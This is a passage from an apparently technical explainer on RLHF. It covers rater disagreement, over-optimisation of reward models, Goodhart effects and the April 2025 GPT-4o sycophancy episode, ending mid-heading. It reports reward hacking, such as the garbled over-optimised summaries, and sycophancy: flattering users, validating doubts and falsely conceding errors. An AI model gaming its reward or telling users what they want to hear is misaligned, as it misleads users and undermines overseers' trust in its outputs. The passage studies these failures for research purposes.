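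Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some things it could already do. Scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and on translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" and worry that large losses would encourage people to use models that are more capable but less aligned.

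Their remedy was to keep practising the original task during reinforcement learning. To the reward and the KL penalty they added a third term:

γ × average log-probability of ordinary text.

This term rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the performance losses on every test, and raters did not like the answers any less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, translation, and a later version of SQuAD. Raising β instead, so that the KL penalty held the policy closer to the reference model, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. The reference model had already moved away from GPT-3, but that can't be the whole explanation, because using GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results.

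### Who the raters were

About 40 contractors supplied the judgements used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they ranked answers as the researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American.

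Ouyang and colleagues say that their model follows the preferences of particular people, not "human values". Contractors made the choices, but the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers decided which questions the model was trained on, and for most of the project those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Customers' wishes can also differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps users on its site for as long as possible.

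The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Screening for similar views probably doesn't explain this, because a separate group, hired through the same companies without a screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This second group had supplied no training data and still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. So the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals, although both groups came from the same labour market.

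Developers can't tell from a 73% agreement rate why raters disagree, however. If all raters share the same view of which answer is better but each makes a mistake 16% of the time, two raters will agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Two randomly chosen raters will also agree about 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but 84% of raters always prefer one kind of answer and 16% always prefer another. In the first case, developers should average out the disagreement because it is noise. In the second, averaging overrides the consistent preference of a minority. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

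### What a single score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the second case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's mood or the instructions the rater received. The reward model must combine the conflicting judgements into one score.

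They prove that it does so by a Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output:

Borda(a) = average over other outputs b of P(a preferred to b).

Under the theorem, the fitted scores put outputs in the same order as their Borda counts if data is unlimited, comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, and the network is flexible enough to produce any set of scores.

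The majority's favourite output wins if there are only two, but it can lose if there are three. Suppose raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. Sixty per cent want brevity and rank the answers short, medium, long. The other 40% want some detail and rank them medium, long, short. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

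| | Short | Medium | Long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty percent of raters rank the short answer first, and it beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But the medium answer has the highest Borda count, because everybody prefers it to the long one. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives scores of about 1.55 for the medium answer, 1.24 for the short one and 0 for the long one. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of raters prefer the medium answer to the short one, when only 40% do. Training a policy on these scores would push it towards medium answers.

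Nobody decided to use this rule, although many people would call the medium answer a fair compromise because no rater ranks it last. The rule's results can also depend on seemingly irrelevant details, such as which other outputs raters compare. If the long answer had never been among the outputs, the short answer would have scored higher. Which outputs raters see depends on what the policy writes and on which models the developers sample from.

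The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who want brevity falsely claimed to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the medium answer's Borda count would fall to 40%, the long answer's would rise to 50%, and the short answer would win with 60%. Paid contractors have little to gain from lying, but users who rate an assistant they rely on might have more.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of benefit when the chatbot includes the information, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. Including it produces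 an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. Comparisons do give the right order in some milder cases, for instance when hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every output. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because it could let a small group with extreme views determine the result.

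Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 research agenda's claim that reward modelling does not depend on any particular ethical view, provided developers can supply enough feedback. That may be true of one person's preferences, but when people disagree, the training procedure determines whose preferences prevail. Lambert and colleagues argue that organisations using the method are accountable for whose preferences they include and how they weigh them.

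### Ways to keep the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each output. In one version, it gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that a rater prefers output a to output b is then

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64%. The network can therefore account for divided opinions by widening the ranges and leaving the means far apart. The spread is meant to capture differences between judgements, so unlike uncertainty from a shortage of data, it needn't shrink as the data grow.

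Developers can look at the outputs with the widest ranges to find out what people disagree about. They can also train cautiously by rewarding each output according to the bottom of its range. For example, one answer might have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 1st percentile is −2.7 for the first answer and −0.2 for the second, so a cautious developer would choose the second despite its lower mean.

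The researchers tested this on a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers. Raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers removed the labels showing which criterion had been used for each pair. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

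| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of fixed score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of fixed score levels, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

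Both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did until the researchers used the bottom of the predicted range. With that change, the better of the two roughly halved the ordinary model's error rate and lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers could also use the models to detect that something was missing from the data. The answers themselves could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

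These results are promising, but the case was fairly easy. The hidden difference was between two sets of instructions, and most people would agree that a chatbot should refuse a harmful request even if a helpful answer would please the user. Caution is harder to justify where two groups simply want different things. Scoring by the bottom of the range comes close to giving each group a veto, and the range doesn't show which group objects or why. It also can't recover information missing from the comparisons, such as how much the Pell Grant matters to a student who needs it. The test used ready-made pairs of answers, so it measured which answers the reward models score higher, not what a policy trained on them would write.

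Other proposals keep track of who made each judgement. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. They add that such models could still affect people outside those groups, and somebody would have to decide which groups to represent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews similar methods from outside RLHF. One, jury learning, preserves the views of dissenting raters instead of reducing them to a majority label. Another predicts each rater's judgement separately, and on subjective tasks it can do better than a model trained on majority votes.

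Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer different answers, which would be a problem for any method that treats a rater's preferences as fixed. If many raters' preferences shifted in the same direction, averaging would not remove the shift, and checks on agreement might miss it because the raters would still agree with one another. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data yet on whether it happens.

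### From a hidden score to the raters' own verdict

By 2022 the method clearly produced results that people preferred. A few hours of comparisons could teach a simulated robot a goal that nobody had written down, and feedback from about 40 contractors could make a language model more useful than one a hundred times its size. But researchers had changed how they measured success. In the 2017 experiments, they graded policies on a true reward that no rater could influence. For summaries and InstructGPT, they relied mainly on the preferences of people hired and instructed in much the same way as those who had supplied the training data.

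That measure can detect a reward model that predicts raters' judgements badly, because a policy that exploits its mistakes will produce answers the raters dislike. But it can't detect an answer that misleads the raters, since the same answer would also mislead the evaluators. If the evaluators of the grasping robot had seen it only through the one camera, its false grasps would have counted as successes. TruthfulQA and the counts of invented facts gave Ouyang and colleagues some protection against this, but both cover only cases where a person can check the answer.

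None of the three studies was designed to test what happens when a policy's work is too hard for its raters to check. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were improving current models and so did not face the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. They still thought the experience was worthwhile, and pointed to earlier work on summarising whole books, where raters already struggle to judge a summary because they would have to read the book first.

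## Measuring what happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

While building their summariser, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, lowering the KL penalty's weight β to optimise harder. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written.

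People liked the summaries more after light optimisation, but with heavier optimisation their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices. One poster had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. An over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. The policy used the same template, which earned a high score for almost any post, to describe a landlord who "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair and an employee who "stubbornly postponees" a replacement.

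This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law also applies to hand-written formulas. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to pick the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with their reward models.

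### A large network in place of the raters

Measuring over-optimisation precisely requires knowing the true quality of outputs from many policies, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

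They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation. In most runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so only PPO's own limits on each update constrained the policy.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is clear in averages over many questions but less consistent on single questions. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

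Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and allowed more optimisation before the decline. The effect of size was smooth enough for the researchers to predict a given proxy's peak gold score.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

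The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit a reward model faster.

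### Two curves and their peaks

The gold score follows a simple curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and set the initial policy's score to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d).

Here a sets how quickly the score climbs at first, b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it, and both differ between the two methods. The second formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

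The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b). The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b·ln d − b, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the height is b·d.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the outputs the policy could produce from worst to best, and let u be an output's position on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 outputs must all fall below it. The average of the logarithm of this density is

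KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is exact if no two outputs can tie. With made-up values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the best-of-n curve gives the following scores.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt. The first ten outputs provide 72% of the maximum gain. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs, even 60,000 outputs reduce the gain only slightly from its peak.

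For reinforcement learning, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4. The gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100, and at about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Training can easily go that far, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n as high as 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is more convincing than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

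Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the reference model than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had found that, at equal average reward, human judges rated the two methods' summaries as similar in quality, although the PPO policy was further from the reference model. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of optimisation, depending on the method.

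Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve with the logarithm also fits the results for these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

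### Why quality falls while the score rises

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest effect, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than random error. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The true score of an output that scores s above average is then, on average,

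s × var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise))

above average. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points better. This makes the proxy too optimistic, but a higher proxy score still means a better output on average, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, the reward model may score a very long answer highly even where extra length no longer helps. They associate this effect with b, which shrinks as the proxy gets larger, and regressional Goodhart with the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score.

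Causal Goodhart can occur even on answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

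### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation by keeping the policy near the outputs the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths and found that a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started. At any given distance from the start, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

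Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty sometimes offers no protection. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the reference model's outputs. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

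Suppose a policy starts producing outputs with errors above t with probability 1/t, and keeps the relative frequencies of its other outputs the same. If t is 1,000, one output in a thousand has an error above 1,000, which adds about one point to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the original chance of exceeding t was 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it was e^(−t).

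| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000027 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the average reward rises by 1.3 to 1.5 points in every row, while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Making the extreme outputs ten times as common would add about ten times as much reward, and the divergence would still vanish at high enough thresholds. Kwa and colleagues prove that if reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any limit on divergence from the reference model, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. Nearly all of that policy's outputs are the same as before, and the rest get their high reward from enormous errors. If true value is light-tailed, the policy is no more useful than the reference model. When reward is light-tailed,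 a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in reward.

The penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, reducing β towards zero raises the true value of the best policy without limit, and there is no over-optimisation.

Independence between the error and true value is the condition most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the outputs with high scores are mediocre. True value has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one point of average quality, and is zero for all others. An output with no error scores above 6 only if its true value is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. But about one draw in 800 is a mediocre output with an error large enough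 to lift its score above 6.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score random strings of tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 outputs from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

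If errors are light-tailed, the proof about heavy tails doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because error and value are not independent, and the features that the proxy overrates also tend to make outputs worse. They also point out that many other kinds of policy score well, so training may never find the disastrous ones. Their proof is best read as a warning against relying on the penalty alone, particularly for new sources of reward.

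Developers can remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, which leaves no enormous errors to exploit. But a cap causes a different problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, once losses pass the cap, a trading system is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Remedies

In the curve for reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same value of *a* for every size of proxy reward model, so a larger proxy helps only by lowering *b*. The peak depends exponentially on *b*. In the earlier example, reducing *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

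The return on extra comparisons is much smaller, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain over the reference policy can't exceed

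σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln m) above average. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by 38%.

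Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for all three proxy sizes, for exact and noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and a method that reweights the policy's outputs by their scores.

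**Early stopping.** The same result suggests that a developer should let the KL divergence grow roughly in line with ln(pM). Stopping much sooner wastes information in the comparisons, and going much further risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. With 100,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, this gives a divergence of about 11.5. But nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the rule is a better guide to how the limit should grow with the data than to the limit itself. In practice, developers have no gold score to watch, so they still have to ask people whether the outputs are getting worse.

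**Fresh comparisons.** Retraining the reward model on the current policy's outputs brings unfamiliar outputs back into its training data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k. In the example where the score peaked at 1.79, splitting the same distance into two rounds would raise it to 3.04. This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. Because a is fixed, the formula also implies that retraining would not reduce regressional Goodhart.

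**Ensembles and uncertainty estimates.** An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Models trained from different random starting points tend to give similar scores to outputs like those in their training data and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so a wide spread of scores is a warning sign. A cautious developer can use the lowest score as the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly used the bottom of a predicted range, but their range reflected divided opinions, whereas the spread in an ensemble reflects a lack of data.

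Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members share. If the training data favour long answers, every member may overrate length, and their scores will agree.

Ensembles also take a lot of computation, because developers have to train and run several large networks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty with a single network instead. An ordinary reward model multiplies each of its many internal features by a weight and adds up the results. Their version replaces the features with factors that can't be negative and are mostly zero for any given answer. It learns a probability distribution for each factor and each weight rather than a fixed number. Training penalises the use of many factors, which discourages the network from relying on incidental features of an answer.

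Duan and colleagues report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation and works better than strong alternatives on unfamiliar data. However, a preference for few factors doesn't ensure that the network keeps the ones that matter. If length reliably predicts raters' choices in the training data, the network could keep a factor for length.

### What a gold model can't show about people

Gao and colleagues measured how well one network tracks another. They acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The experiment treats the second network's "gold" scores as correct, so it can't detect outputs that please raters for bad reasons.

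For example, when the researchers increased n to 30,000 for the sponge riddle, the winning answer was a clumsy sentence about water damage from potholes. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge". Anyone who knows the riddle would say the gold model got this wrong, but in the experiment the pothole answer counts as an improvement.

The gold model is also far more consistent than a group of people. It always gives the same answer the same score, and its scores rank all the answers to a prompt in a single order. Adding noise to the labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, imitates raters who make random mistakes, but it doesn't imitate groups who want different things or a mistake that most raters share. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to transfer. Their proxies and gold model were all versions of GPT-3. If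 they made the same errors, a policy could exploit those errors without losing any gold score, and the measured damage would be too small.

The human ratings from Stiennon and colleagues confirm that quality rises and then falls when people are the judges, but they don't establish that the exact curves, or the effects of proxy size and data, are the same for people. The flaws in the most heavily optimised summaries were also easy for raters to spot, because "pls halp" obviously doesn't belong in a good summary, whereas fluent mistakes might have fooled them.

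## ChatGPT in April 2025: reward from users' thumbs up

Raters find flattery harder to catch than a garbled summary, because they may enjoy it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic.

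OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out in the week of the withdrawal, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about the training. Besides flattering people, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

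### A new reward alongside the old ones

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each reward has a weight, and the model learns to increase the weighted combination.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

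Unlike InstructGPT's hired raters, ChatGPT users rate single answers to their own questions, by their own standards, and only when they choose to. Neither post explains how OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither post reports a training run with every change except the thumbs reward, which would have isolated its effect. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not show that they were the main cause.

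### How the weights decide the outcome

An invented example shows how one reward can hold another in check. Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. The thumbs reward gives 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and the primary reward gives 0 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, an agreeing answer earns w and a correcting answer earns 1 − w. With β = 0.5, the formula for the ideal policy gives

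share agreeing = 0.3 × exp(w/0.5) / [0.3 × exp(w/0.5) + 0.7 × exp((1 − w)/0.5)].

| Weight on thumbs | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% |

With a weight of 0.2 on the thumbs reward, training cuts agreement from 30% to 11%. With a weight of 0.6, it raises agreement to 39%, although the users' preferences and the primary reward are the same in both cases.

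Adding a second reward can weaken the primary reward's influence even if its weight stays the same. A model trained with only the primary reward, at a weight of 1, agrees with users' mistakes 5% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward at a weight of 0.6 raises this to 16%. That is still below the reference model's 30%, but it is about three times the rate that users of the earlier version were used to.

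### Good test results and a few doubts

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automatic tests of a model's abilities and safety, and experienced staff talk to it. The company then gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the model.

The April version did well on most of the automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not told the testers to look for it, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in releasing the version on the basis of the favourable figures despite the testers' impressions.

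The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it counted users' thumbs-up ratings, and training had just pushed the policy to earn more of them. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. InstructGPT's evaluation had the same weakness. The expert testers had a different standard in mind because they knew the Model Spec well, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy.

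OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The article also reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers had deliberately trained sycophancy through RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

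OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and describe each update's known limitations. These promises mostly concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI wrote more about the reward in its earlier post, where it said it was changing how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

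### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

Researchers already had evidence that human judgements could reward sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even when the user suggested a wrong answer only tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the real author analysed it as a poem by Plath.

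To see whether human feedback was partly responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training helpful assistants. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer raters chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

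Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared the model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

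To make the comparison deliberately difficult, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. The 95% figure therefore comes from comparing highly optimized sycophantic answers with plain statements of fact, and isn't an estimate of how often the reward model makes this mistake in ordinary use. Human raters also preferred corrections that came with an explanation overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The raters didn't necessarily hold the false beliefs themselves, but they couldn't look anything up, so part of the problem was that they couldn't tell which answer was true.

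Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an ordinary assistant, sycophancy fell in two ways, as the chosen answers adopted the user's suggested answer less often and repeated the user's mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes became more common. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

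A newer analysis suggests that human feedback is less to blame for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is often the right response, because users are often right. They had a language model judge how strongly each answer in three collections of human comparisons validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer validated the user more than, as much as, or less than the other answer.

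| Collection | More | Equal | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for validation was weak and often strongest where the user's claim was valid, which is evidence that they don't simply like flattery. But if agreeing is usually right in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

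### When training makes sycophancy worse

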